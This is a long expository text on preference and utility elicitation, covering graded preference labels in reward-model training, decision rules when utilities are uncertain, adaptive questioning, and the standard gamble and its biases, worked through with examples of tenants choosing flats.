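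Afsharrad and colleagues fitted the ordered-response model itself to labels from human annotators, learning the thresholds together with the scores. They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested each on two benchmarks, giving 12 settings. The version with symmetric thresholds, where "much better" begins at the same distance in both directions, beat all three fixed schemes in seven settings. Its average score was 71.1 per cent, compared with 69.4 for weights, 69.1 for margins and 66.8 for target probabilities. In individual settings, its score ranged from four points above that of the best fixed scheme to four points below. Each result comes from one training run, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

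The case for learned thresholds is stronger when the aim is to predict the labels. On 448 new comparisons from HelpSteer2, with seven possible labels, the model with learned thresholds predicted the exact label 30 per cent of the time and came within one grade 73 per cent of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to the scores of reward models already trained with the fixed schemes, and the best of these reached 16 and 49 per cent. On HelpSteer3, the model with learned thresholds reached about 55 and 85 per cent.

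If a model learns the thresholds and its scores put every training comparison under the correct label, doubling all the scores and thresholds always improves the measured fit, so they grow without limit. The noise in the labels normally sets the unit, so a perfect fit leaves the unit undetermined. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this growth by penalizing large thresholds, so the size of the unit depends partly on the penalty they choose.

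Khorasani and colleagues tested whether labels contain information beyond the direction of the preference. They took comparisons from HelpSteer3 with at least three annotators, held one annotator out, and kept the cases where the others agreed on which answer was better. The held-out annotator agreed with them in 96.35 per cent of 3,236 cases when their average strength was at most 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 3, and in all 3,929 cases when it was higher. Stronger labels therefore predict agreement. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the grades are evenly spaced, or whether a strong label reflects a large difference or merely little noise.

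Their training results for fixed margins are less encouraging. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and then had a reward model judge the answers to 800 prompts. With margins of 1, 2 and 3, a 1-billion-parameter model won 50.6 per cent of its contests against the same model trained without margins, no clear gain. An 8-billion-parameter model won 54.8 per cent, plus or minus about 3.4 points.

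Letting the noise vary produced a larger gain. Khorasani and colleagues estimated a separate noise scale for each prompt and corrected for answer length. The larger model then won 65.3 per cent of its contests, compared with 56.6 per cent with the length correction and a constant noise scale. This is consistent with noise differing between pairs, although they warn that their estimated scale may also reflect other errors in the model.

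### When judges use the words differently

The models above apply one set of thresholds to every judge, but judges differ widely in how strong a preference they mean by the same word. They also differ in how readily they declare a tie. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found that the share of ties ranged from 0 to 25.7 per cent across annotators, and that those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Annotators varied even more when they rated one item at a time. Some gave the highest or lowest score 10 per cent of the time and others 81 per cent.

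Shared thresholds can adjust to a labeling habit that all the judges have in common. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted the training labels by one grade, the model's accuracy barely changed, because the thresholds moved with them. But if half the judges use strong words freely and the other half use them sparingly, the shared thresholds end up in between and are wrong for both groups.

One remedy is to estimate separate thresholds for each judge. The first tenant and her partner have the same utilities but use "much" differently. With separate thresholds, "much" might begin at a difference of 0.4 for her and 0.75 for him, so their answers would no longer contradict each other. This method requires many answers from each judge. When there are too few, the analyst can group judges who use the labels similarly, or let the thresholds depend on characteristics such as age and on a random element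 for each judge. Cattelan describes both approaches.

Even with separate thresholds, the analyst can't compare how strongly two judges feel. Someone whose choices are very consistent may have strong preferences or may just be careful. The model estimates only the ratio of utility difference to noise, so it would give both kinds of judge the same utilities.

The other remedy is to compare labels only within one judge's answers. *ResponseRank* groups the comparisons by annotator and ranks each group from the strongest preference to the weakest, with an imaginary comparison of strength 0 at the bottom. The model is then trained to give scores that make these rankings probable. At each place in the ranking, the chance that a comparison comes next is proportional to exp(s), where s is the preferred answer's lead in score. With two comparisons and leads of 2 and 1, the larger comes first with probability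 e²/(e² + e + 1), or 0.67. The smaller then comes ahead of the imaginary one with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.49. The method never compares one annotator's "clearly better" with another's, and for a group with a single comparison it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

*ResponseRank* tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 annotators, four per pair, compared answers from language models and called each preference slight or clear. Using the stated strengths raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 points over plain choices, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Response times did worse than the stated strengths, perhaps because the recorded time included giving reasons and other ratings. The strength labels may have helped little partly because the scale had only two grades, which annotators used unequally, so few of one person's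 comparisons could be ranked against each other.

Ranking the comparisons by agreement among the four annotators worked much better. It raised accuracy by 3.0 points and matched the final accuracy of plain choices with about 30 per cent fewer comparisons. But this requires several annotators for every pair, and agreement measures how widely people share a preference, which can differ from how strongly any of them holds it.

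## Making a decision when labels leave the utilities uncertain

The second tenant's labels don't fix the utilities of flats B and C, but they limit them enough to settle some decisions. Set flat A at 1 and flat D at 0. She called C strongly better than D and A only moderately better than C, so u(C) is greater than 1 − u(C), which puts C above 0.5. She also called B moderately better than C and A very weakly better than B. So u(B) − u(C) is greater than 1 − u(B), and moving the terms around gives

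u(C) < 2u(B) − 1.

Because C is above 0.5, B must be above 0.75. Her other labels add nothing to these limits.

Each possible pair of values for B and C is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The ranking alone allows every point where B is greater than C, a triangle with an area of 1/2. The labels leave a smaller triangle with corners at (0.75, 0.5), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1). Its area is ½ × 0.25 × 0.5, or 1/16, so the labels rule out seven eighths of the area the ranking allowed.

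Suppose for now that her scale of preference strength is also her risk utility. The landlord offers her flat C for certain or a ballot in which she gets A if she wins and D if she loses. If her chance of winning is 45 per cent, the ballot is worth 0.45. C is worth more than 0.5 under every utility function compatible with her labels, so she should take C. If her chance is 60 per cent, the ballot is worth 0.6, and her labels don't determine whether C is worth more than that. She should enter the ballot if C is worth 0.55 but take C if it is worth 0.7. C is worth 0.56 on the MACBETH scale, which would make the ballot the better choice, but it is worth more than 0.6 on other scales that fit her labels equally well.

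### Adding one numerical answer

Suppose the analyst now asks a standard gamble question about C, and the tenant is indifferent at a 60 per cent chance of A. That puts u(C) at 0.6. It also narrows the range for u(B), because 2u(B) − 1 must be above 0.6.

| What the analyst knows | Range for B | Range for C |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Ranking, and C = 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Labels | 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
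| Labels, and C = 0.6 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Labels, and B = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

Given the number for C, B's range is half as wide with the labels as with the ranking alone. The labels also reduce the effect of an imprecise answer. If the analyst trusts the 0.6 only to within 0.05, B's lower limit drops by half that amount, from 0.8 to 0.775.

An analyst can therefore start with labels, then ask numerical questions only about consequences that matter to the decision and whose utilities are still uncertain. A number for B would have been less useful here, because C's utility could still be above or below 0.6.

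### Two decision rules

Jansen and colleagues use two rules for choosing between acts, which are options whose consequences depend on something uncertain, such as the result of a ballot. Under the first rule, an act is best if its expected utility is at least as high as every other act's under every compatible utility function. If the probabilities are uncertain too, this must hold for every probability distribution the analyst considers possible.

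The second rule compares intervals. The analyst calculates the lowest and highest expected utility each act could have. An act is best if its lowest value is at least as high as the highest value of every other act.

The second rule is easier to explain but discards information. Suppose the tenant can have B for certain or an even chance of A or C. The even chance has expected utility (1 + u(C))/2, which is always less than u(B) because u(C) is less than 2u(B) − 1, so under the first rule she should take B. But both options have the interval 0.75 to 1, so the second rule doesn't separate them. It also doesn't separate a certain B from a certain C, although she has said she prefers B. Comparing the ends of the intervals ignores the fact that the values of B and C must come from the same utility function.

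Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2022), in *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty*, show how to check the first rule with linear programs. To test whether one act is at least as good as another, the analyst subtracts the second act's expected utility from the first's and checks that the smallest possible difference isn't negative. For flat C against the 45 per cent ballot, the difference can't fall below 0.05, so C passes. Against the 60 per cent ballot it can fall to −0.1, so C fails. The ballot fails the reverse test because C could be worth up to 0.4 more. The analyst can still reject any act that another act beats. If all three options were on offer, the 45 per cent ballot would drop out and the tenant would have to choose between flat C and the 60 per cent ballot.

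*Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) makes the same distinction with the words "necessary" and "possible". The tenant necessarily prefers C to the 45 per cent ballot, because every compatible function rates C higher, but only possibly prefers C to the 60 per cent ballot, because only some do.

If the tenant has to decide without answering more questions, the analyst needs a further principle. One is minimax regret, which chooses the act whose largest possible loss, compared with the best alternative, is smallest. The tenant could lose up to 0.1 by taking C and up to 0.4 by entering the 60 per cent ballot, so she should take C. *RIGA* (2023) uses minimax regret to guide its questions, which continue until the largest possible loss falls below a tolerance set in advance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the analyst could stop here.

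Another way to reach a decision is to keep only the utilities that pass the consistency test with a margin of at least δ. Jansen and colleagues describe δ roughly as the smallest utility difference the decision maker wants to take into account. They prove that raising δ can only add acts to those that count as best and remove acts from those that remain undominated.

δ needs to be chosen carefully because it can determine the decision by itself. With δ at 0.1, flat C's utility must lie between 0.55 and 0.7, so it's unclear whether C is better than the 60 per cent ballot. With δ at 0.135, C's utility can't be above 0.595, so the ballot is better, although minimax regret favoured C on the same labels. An analyst should therefore use a large δ only if the tenant has agreed that she doesn't care about smaller differences, and not because it produces an answer.

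### Stopping before all the answers are in

An analyst can apply either rule after every answer and stop as soon as one act is best. By Proposition 6 of Jansen and colleagues, this act would still be best if the decision maker answered every remaining question, because each answer can only remove utility functions from the compatible set, and an inequality that holds for the whole set also holds for every subset. This result depends on their assumptions that the decision maker uses the labels correctly and that her true preferences are consistent.

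The converse doesn't hold, since an act that isn't yet recognised as best may turn out to be. Suppose the analyst uses the interval rule with a δ of 1/7, and the tenant can have C or a ballot with a four in seven chance of A. Her labels for A over C and C over D show that C is worth at least 4/7, so C is a best act. Once she has labelled every pair, C must be worth exactly 4/7, so the ballot is equally good. Someone who needs just one best act can stop as soon as one is recognised, but someone who wants a list of all of them may miss some by stopping then.

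Jansen and colleagues illustrate early stopping with two acts and consequences numbered 1 to 8. Each act's consequence depends on which of four equally likely states occurs. The decision maker uses grades 1 to 5.

| State | First act gives | Second act gives | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 better than 7, grade 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 better than 5, grade 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 better than 2, grade 2 |
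| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 better than 1, grade 3 |

The first act wins in states 1 and 4 and loses in states 2 and 3. Four times the difference in expected utility is

[u(8) − u(7)] − [u(6) − u(5)] + [u(3) − u(1)] − [u(4) − u(2)].

The gain in state 1 has a higher grade than the loss in state 2, and the gain in state 4 has a higher grade than the loss in state 3. The sum is therefore positive under every compatible utility function, and the first act is best. The decision maker has labelled only four of the 28 pairs.

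Her complete ranking alone would not have settled this choice. Only the first act can give consequence 8, the best of all, but the second act is twice as likely to give one of the best three. Different labels might also have left it unsettled. If she had graded her preference for 8 over 7 as 1, that grade would have tied with the grade for the loss in state 2, and the analyst would have had to ask more questions.

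The four labels would also be enough if the analyst knew only that state 1 was the most likely, followed by states 2, 4 and 3. Each gain would then be at least as likely as the smaller loss paired with it.

### How much the choice of questions matters

In the example, the analyst asked only about pairs of consequences that the two acts produce in the same state. This shortcut does not obviously extend to three or more acts, so Jansen and colleagues added a third act and simulated other ways of choosing pairs. When they presented pairs at random, the median number of pairs needed for a decision was 14 over 100 runs. They then generated 100 artificial earlier users with preferences similar to the decision maker's and asked first about the pairs on which those users agreed most, which lowered the median to 12.

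In a second simulation, half of the earlier users had roughly the opposite preferences to the other half. Choosing pairs by agreement among all earlier users left the median at 15, the same as choosing them at random. When Jansen and colleagues instead used the decision maker's answers so far to find similar earlier users and predict which pair to ask about next, the median fell to 11. Neither simulation involved real people, who may not fall into such neat groups.

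The savings from data about other users look modest next to the four questions that settled the original choice. In the first simulation, the third act gives the same consequences as the second with the same probabilities, only in different states, so those four labels would still have been enough. Random questioning took 14 questions because most of the pairs had little bearing on the decision. Choosing questions based on the acts' consequences saved far more questions than using data about other users did.

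### Choosing the next question

Recent methods choose each question based on the previous answers. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, propose one for finding the best of several options with the AHP. The decision maker first makes enough comparisons to link all the options. The program ranks them, and she compares the leader with the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it. The program then updates the ranking, and the process repeats. It stops when the estimated probability of losing more than 5 per cent by choosing the leader is at most 10 per cent, or after twice as many extra questions as there are options.

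In simulations with 11 and 15 options, this stopping rule saved 11 to 36 per cent of the extra questions allowed, or 8 to 24 per cent of all questions. Of the runs that stopped because the estimated risk was low enough, at most 9.5 per cent had a loss above 5 per cent. With a more optimistic assumption about the noise in people's answers, that figure rose to as much as 17.7 per cent.

Most of the omitted comparisons seem to matter little. The next table shows how often the method found the best of 15 options when it used all of its extra questions, for a total of 45 comparisons.

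| Noise in the answers | 45 comparisons | All 105 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| Medium | 75.2% | 76.1% |
| High | 65.2% | 67.5% |

These results don't apply directly to labels, because the method requires numerical ratios to update its ranking. Someone who compared options without error could find the best of 15 in 14 comparisons, so the remaining questions mainly protect against mistakes. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek have not yet tested the method with people.

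According to *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026), if every question involves the current best solution, the search can get stuck on a solution that is better only than similar ones. Active learning methods reduce this risk by also asking about options whose value is uncertain.

An analyst who wants to know the utilities themselves needs different questions. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, study utilities for amounts of money. They find the amount whose utility has the widest possible range and ask a standard gamble question, in which the person chooses between that amount for certain and a gamble between the best and worst amounts. They set the chance of winning the best amount at the middle of the range, so either answer halves the range.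 In their example, the first question halves the area between the highest and lowest possible utility curves, while a question about a randomly chosen amount reduces it by only a sixth.

For the second tenant, C has the widest range, from 0.5 to 1, so the analyst would ask whether she prefers C or a 75 per cent chance of A. If she chose C, a quarter of the triangle of possible utilities would remain, and if she chose the gamble, three quarters would. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) describes a method that instead cuts the set of compatible utilities through its centre. The centre of the tenant's triangle has C at two thirds, so a question about a 67 per cent chance of A would split the triangle more evenly, leaving either four ninths or five ninths of it. Neither question is sure to settle the choice between C and the 60 per cent ballot, but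 the analyst could ask her about that choice directly.

Chen and colleagues prove that their questions eventually identify the true utility function, but the proof guarantees only slow progress. For the steepest curves allowed in their example, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes about 4,400 questions. They report much faster progress in simulations. The proof also assumes that every answer is correct, because one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true utilities.

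In *Preference Construction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give every utility function a probability, so a wrong answer makes the true one less likely without ruling it out. Their program also plans several questions ahead. In simulations, this reduced uncertainty more than choosing questions at random or planning only one or two steps ahead.

Tolerating errors makes a method less accurate when there are few of them. On one dataset, Wang and colleagues compared a basic version of their approach with a method that treats each answer as a strict constraint. They scored how well each method recovered the simulated preferences, with 1 as the maximum. At the lowest error rate, the strict method scored 0.96 and theirs scored 0.92. At the highest, the strict method scored 0.80 and theirs scored 0.85.

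An analyst with labels faces a similar trade-off when deciding whether to trust differences of a single grade. If the analyst counts only differences of two grades or more, the second tenant's triangle grows from 1/16 to 1/6, and C could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This reopens even the choice between C and the 45 per cent ballot. The analyst can settle it by asking the tenant directly whether moving from D to C is a greater improvement than moving from C to A.

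## Standard gambles and other numerical questions

A numerical answer about flat C fixed one of the second tenant's two unknown utilities, which helps only if the number is accurate. The table shows four ways analysts can ask for numbers, with flat A's utility set at 1 and flat D's at 0.

| Method | What the person compares | What she states | What the answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability equivalence | C for certain, or A with chance p and otherwise D | The chance p | u(C) = p |
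| Certainty equivalence | x for certain, or y with a fixed chance p and otherwise z | The consequence x | u(x) = pu(y) + (1 − p)u(z) |
| Trade-off method | Two gambles, in two successive questions | One consequence in each question | u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀) |
| Direct rating | C, with A at 100 points and D at 0 | A number of points | v(C) = points/100 |

Probability equivalence and certainty equivalence are both forms of the standard gamble. Probability equivalence finds the utility of a given consequence, so it works for any list of consequences, such as four flats. Certainty equivalence finds a consequence with a given utility, so it needs consequences that vary smoothly, such as money or time. Suppose an analyst wants a tenant's utilities for travel time alone, with 10 minutes at 1 and 60 minutes at 0. He offers her an even chance of either and asks what certain travel time would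 be just as good. If she says 40 minutes, that time has a utility of 0.5. Her answer for an even chance of 10 or 40 minutes then has a utility of 0.75, and her answer for an even chance of 40 or 60 minutes has a utility of 0.25.

Direct rating is the quickest method and involves no probabilities. However, Wakker and Deneffe (1996) point out in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown* that expected utility theory does not require a person's ratings to equal her risk utilities. The ratings could be any increasing transformation of them. For example, if the first tenant's ratings were proportional to the square roots of her risk utilities, she would give flat C 55 points instead of 30.

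### Finding the point of indifference

Few people can immediately name the chance at which they would be indifferent, so analysts usually narrow it down through a series of choices. To value flat C, the analyst offers the first tenant either C for certain or a ballot between A and D, and changes the chance of A after each choice. Halving the remaining range each time keeps the number of choices small.

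| Chance of A in the ballot | Her choice | Range for u(C) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Ballot | 0 to 0.5 |
| 25% | Flat C | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 37.5% | Ballot | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 31.25% | Ballot | 0.25 to 0.3125 |

The midpoint of the last range is 0.28, close to the 0.3 she gave when the analyst asked for the number outright.

Brazier and Dolan (2005), in *Evidence of preference construction in a comparison of variants*, describe two other procedures that health researchers use. In the "ping pong" version, an interviewer alternates between high and low chances that get closer together. The tenant would face chances of 100, 10, 90, 20, 80 and then 30 per cent, where she could no longer choose. In the "titration" version, she would get a list of chances from 100 per cent down to 0 in steps of five. She would tick those at which she would certainly enter the ballot, cross those at which she would certainly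 refuse, and mark where the choice was hardest. If she marked several as hardest, the analyst would take the middle one.

The best and worst consequences have utilities of 1 and 0 by convention, so n consequences require n − 2 indifference points. The four flats need two, and a list of ten consequences needs eight. With four choices for each point, ten consequences take 32 choices, and each elicited utility is still uncertain by about ±0.03. The analyst also has to know which consequences are best and worst before starting.

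### When the stated probability is not the utility

Reading the stated probability as the utility assumes that the tenant follows expected utility theory, and so treats an 80 per cent chance as exactly 0.8. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose between gambles, replaces the probability p with a decision weight w(p). A person who is indifferent at p then has a utility of w(p) for the sure consequence. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, give the formula that Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992:

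w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

When γ is 1, w(p) equals p. Tversky and Kahneman found a median γ of 0.61 for gains. The first tenant was indifferent between flat B and an 80 per cent chance of A, so the utility of B is w(0.8). With γ at 0.61, 0.8^0.61 is 0.873 and 0.2^0.61 is 0.375. Their sum, 1.247, raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.437. Dividing 0.873 by 1.437 gives 0.61, so the utility of B would be about 0.61 rather than 0.80.

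The function gives too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, and the switch comes between 0.3 and 0.4. The correction therefore only moves the 30 per cent she stated for flat C to 0.32. But it changes the step from B to A from the smallest of the three single steps, at 0.2, to the largest, at 0.39, even though she had called A only slightly better than B. Either the average correction doesn't suit this tenant, or her labels and her choices between gambles measure different things.

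### Equivalent questions, different answers

If people followed expected utility theory, probability equivalence and certainty equivalence would give the same utilities. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested this by asking people one kind of question and later using their answers to ask the other kind. Someone who considers a sure $100 as good as a 70 per cent chance of $200 should answer $100 when asked what sure sum is as good as that chance.

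Morrison (1998), in *The Endowment Effect and Expected Utility*, reports that four groups each answered four such pairs of questions. The groups covered gains and losses and both orders of asking. In all 16 cases, people tended to be more risk-averse when they adjusted the probability than when they adjusted the sure amount, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

Probability weighting cannot explain this gap. A person who replaces p with w(p) does so in both questions, so the same equation links the gamble and the sure amount whichever she adjusts. Hershey and Schoemaker attribute the gap to a change in the reference point. When the analyst fixes the sure amount, people start to think of it as theirs. They then see the gamble as a chance of a gain combined with a chance of a loss, and because losses weigh more heavily than gains, they demand a higher chance of winning.

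Morrison prefers a broader explanation, the endowment effect, which makes people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. A person who starts with the gamble should therefore ask for a larger sure amount in exchange, and so seem less averse to risk. Hershey and Schoemaker had already concluded that this explanation didn't fit the size or the pattern of the differences. Morrison answers that the differences in all 16 cases are in the direction it predicts.

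Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, found the gap again with real payments and instructions that never mentioned owning or trading anything. About half of the 136 students completed lists that compared a fixed sum, such as $10, with a rising chance of $30. The rest completed lists that compared a fixed gamble, such as an even chance of $30, with a rising sum. The odds of a risk-averse answer were between three and four times as high in the first group as in the second, which was close to risk neutral. Each student answered only one kind of question, so answers to one kind could not have influenced answers to the other.

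The experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues found a similar discrepancy for health. In the first session, 65 economics students stated what chance of 13 years in full health, with immediate death as the alternative, would be as good as living 13 years in poor health. At least a week later, each student saw the same gamble with that chance filled in and stated how many years in poor health would match it. A consistent student would have answered 13 years, but for the milder of two health problems the median answer was 17. When the original figure was 24 or 38 years, the medians were 27 and 42.

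Not every study finds a gap. Ruggeri and Coretti (2015), in *Do Probability and Certainty Equivalent Techniques Lead to Inconsistent Results?*, used both methods to interview people about length and quality of life, and found no significant average difference in their attitudes to risk. With both methods, people avoided risk when life-years were at stake and sought it when quality of life was. Individual inconsistencies can cancel out in an average, so this result doesn't show that each person's two answers agreed. It does suggest that the size of the gap depends on the consequences and on how the interviewer presents them.

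Even two versions of the same question can produce different utilities. Brazier and Dolan had 58 university staff and students value seven health states by probability equivalence. One group used ping pong for the first four states and titration for the other three, and the other group did the reverse. For the first four states, average utilities were 0.11, 0.04, 0.13 and 0.14 higher with titration, and all of these differences except the 0.04 were statistically significant. Health economists have suggested that even a difference of 0.03 could matter. For the last three states, the averages differed little or not at all. Brazier and Dolan suggest that each group carried over its level of caution from the first method to the second, which would bring the averages closer.

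People refused to take any risk in 25 of the 203 titration answers, compared with 6 of 203 for ping pong. One participant said that ping pong "yo's, yo's you around", while titration made people more cautious. The two methods differed in both the order of the probabilities and how they were administered, and either could have affected the answers. An interviewer ran the ping pong version with a display board, while participants filled in the titration list themselves.

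Mixing questions from several series can reduce such effects, because participants then cannot easily see that the questions are closing in on a number. *Reducing preference reversals* (Pinto-Prades, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues, 2018) compared standard gambles with direct choices. A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses one option over another but gives the other a higher value. Reversals were less common when the experimenters mixed the series. An analyst could do the same with the tenant by alternating between questions about B and questions about C. People with more precise preferences also showed fewer reversals, which suggests that part of the inconsistency comes from preferences too vague to support an exact number.

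### Making the probabilities cancel

Wakker and Deneffe designed the trade-off method for people who distort probabilities or don't know them. In one of their experiments, 54 students and medical residents imagined that they had one of two diseases, without knowing which, and had to choose between two operations. How long they would survive depended on both the disease and the operation.

| | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
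|---|---|---|
| Common operation | 5 | 6 |
| New operation | 2 | x₁ |

Each participant stated the x₁ that made the operations equally good. That answer then replaced the 6 in the table, and the participant stated a new value, x₂, for the new operation. If s is the weight a participant gives to disease 2 and t the weight for disease 1, the two answers imply

s[u(x₁) − u(6)] = t[u(5) − u(2)]

s[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = t[u(5) − u(2)].

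The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal, and dividing by s gives u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(6). The analyst doesn't need to know either weight or the probability of either disease, as long as the weights stay the same across questions. In the later version of prospect theory, a weight can also depend on whether its outcome is the better or worse one in the gamble. Wakker and Deneffe allowed for this by keeping the outcomes for disease 1 below those for disease 2.

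Two more answers produced x₃ and x₄. The five durations are equally spaced in utility, so an analyst can assign them utilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This method uses only choices to produce the same kind of evenly spaced scale that Suppes and Winet derived from difference comparisons.

The same participants then answered certainty equivalence questions, and 20 of them also answered probability equivalence questions about their own x₁, x₂ and x₃. A second experiment, which had 36 participants with usable data, repeated this for money. The table shows the average answers.

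| Utility from the trade-off method | Years, trade-off method | Years, certainty equivalence | Stated probability, years | Stated probability, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

If expected utility theory held, the two columns of years would match, and the stated probabilities would equal the utilities in the first column. The differences for years were all statistically significant, but for money only the stated probabilities differed significantly from the trade-off results. The trade-off method gave similar utility curves for years and money, so Wakker and Deneffe conclude that people were more cautious about years than about money mainly because they departed from expected utility.

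The trade-off method has its own drawbacks. Each question involves two gambles, and each answer is used in the next question, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Wakker and Deneffe had to exclude 13 of the 54 participants in the first experiment, nine for incomplete or contradictory answers and four because no length of life was long enough to serve as x₄. The method also needs consequences that can take in-between values. There are no such values between four flats, so an analyst would have to vary something else, such as the rent.

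### Comparing one gamble with another

Much of the inconsistency seems to arise when one option is certain. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, therefore proposed comparing gambles only with other gambles. The analyst could ask the tenant what chance of flat A would be as good as a 50 per cent chance of flat B, with flat D as the alternative in both. If she says 40 per cent, then 0.5 × u(B) = 0.4 and B has a utility of 0.8. Probability weighting affects both sides of this equation and partly cancels. With the 1992 weighting function, the correct utility would be w(0.4)/w(0.5), or 0.88. The error is 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the ordinary standard gamble.

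Bleichrodt and colleagues included this method in their experiment. For 24 years in the milder health state, the median utility was 0.68 when students compared the state with a gamble and 0.49 when they compared two gambles. In *Uncertainty Equivalents*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2011) found that expected utility described choices well when outcomes were far from certain, but failed near certainty for about 40 per cent of people. *Equal Tails* (2015) proposes another modification, which gives all the options in a comparison the same range of outcomes.

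McCord and de Neufville also warn against chaining, in which the answer to one question becomes part of the next. Suppose the analyst values flat C against a ballot between B and D, then multiplies the answer by the utility of B. With the first tenant's utilities, the correct answers are 37.5 and 80 per cent, which multiply to 0.30. If she asks for five percentage points more each time, the result is 0.36, whereas a single question about C would give 0.35. Morrison notes that several health studies found higher utilities with chained gambles than with single ones, as the endowment effect would predict.

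### Correcting the answers afterwards

An analyst can also keep the standard gamble and correct the answers. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) argue that expected utility can remain the standard for good decisions even though it describes people's answers poorly. They adjust the answers for probability weighting and loss aversion before using them in an expected utility calculation.

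For probability equivalence, the correction treats the sure consequence as the reference point. Winning the ballot is then a gain of 1 − u, and losing it is a loss of u. If losses count λ times as much as gains, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, indifference means that

w⁺(p)(1 − u) = λw⁻(1 − p)u

and therefore

u = w⁺(p)/[w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)].

Tversky and Kahneman's estimates were 2.25 for λ and 0.69 for the γ of losses. The next table applies them to the tenants' answers.

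| Answer | Stated probability | Corrected for weighting | Corrected for weighting and loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenant, flat C | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Second tenant, flat C | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| First tenant, flat B | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

In the experiment of Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, these corrections removed the discrepancy between probability and certainty equivalence. They worked less well in the later experiment with 65 students, which compared five methods in pairs for two health states and three durations, making 60 comparisons. Under expected utility, with every year of life counting equally, 44 of the 60 differences were statistically significant. The number fell to 33 with the 1992 estimates and to 15 with new values estimated from the students' own answers, although testing a theory on the same data used to estimate its values favors the theory.

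The new estimates of γ for gains ranged from 0.73 to 0.95. At these values, weighting alone would change a stated 0.80 to between 0.69 and 0.79, a much smaller correction than to 0.61. Andreoni and Sprenger's results are also evidence against prospect theory's account of weighting.

The trade-off results provide another check on the correction. With the 1992 estimates, the full correction changes the average probabilities for years in Wakker and Deneffe's experiment from 0.54, 0.70 and 0.88 to 0.31, 0.42 and 0.61. The trade-off method gave 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The correction brings the two lower values much closer to these but overshoots the highest. The correction is therefore a reasonable way to see how far a utility might move, but for an individual it may replace one error with another. If a decision depends on it, the analyst should ask the person further questions.

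### Allowing for mistakes

The remedies so far address systematic distortions, but people also answer inconsistently for no apparent reason. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) reports that people who face the same risky choice again make the same decision only about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

Halving the range with each choice makes the result very sensitive to such mistakes. If the first tenant accidentally chose flat C over the 50 per cent ballot, the analyst would only ask about higher chances from then on. Even if the tenant answered the next three questions correctly, the analyst would put C at about 0.53, far from 0.3.

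Chen and Liu instead treat each choice as evidence. They apply the logistic model for plain comparisons to the options' expected utilities, which gives

P(X chosen over Y) = 1/(1 + exp(−[EU(X) − EU(Y)]/σ)),

where σ measures the size of the errors. Suppose σ is 0.1 and flat C has a utility of 0.3. The tenant would then choose the ballot over C 12 per cent of the time when the chance of A is 10 per cent, 50 per cent of the time when it is 30 per cent, and 88 per cent of the time when it is 50 per cent. The analyst fits the utilities and σ to all her choices together, so one slip has less influence if there are enough other choices.

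With gambles, the utilities of the best and worst consequences set the unit of the scale, and the known probabilities show how large a difference of 0.1 is. The analyst no longer has to use the noise to set the unit and can estimate the noise separately.

Chen and Liu developed their method for amounts of money. They require the utility curve to rise, to get no steeper as the amount grows, and to stay below a maximum slope. These restrictions help when there are few choices, and under certain conditions on the gambles, the estimates approach the true curve as choices accumulate. Chen and Liu tested the method on a simulated decision maker. Requiring the curve to get no steeper rules out anyone who seeks risk, so the method would not have suited the people in Ruggeri and Coretti's study when they faced gambles on quality of life.

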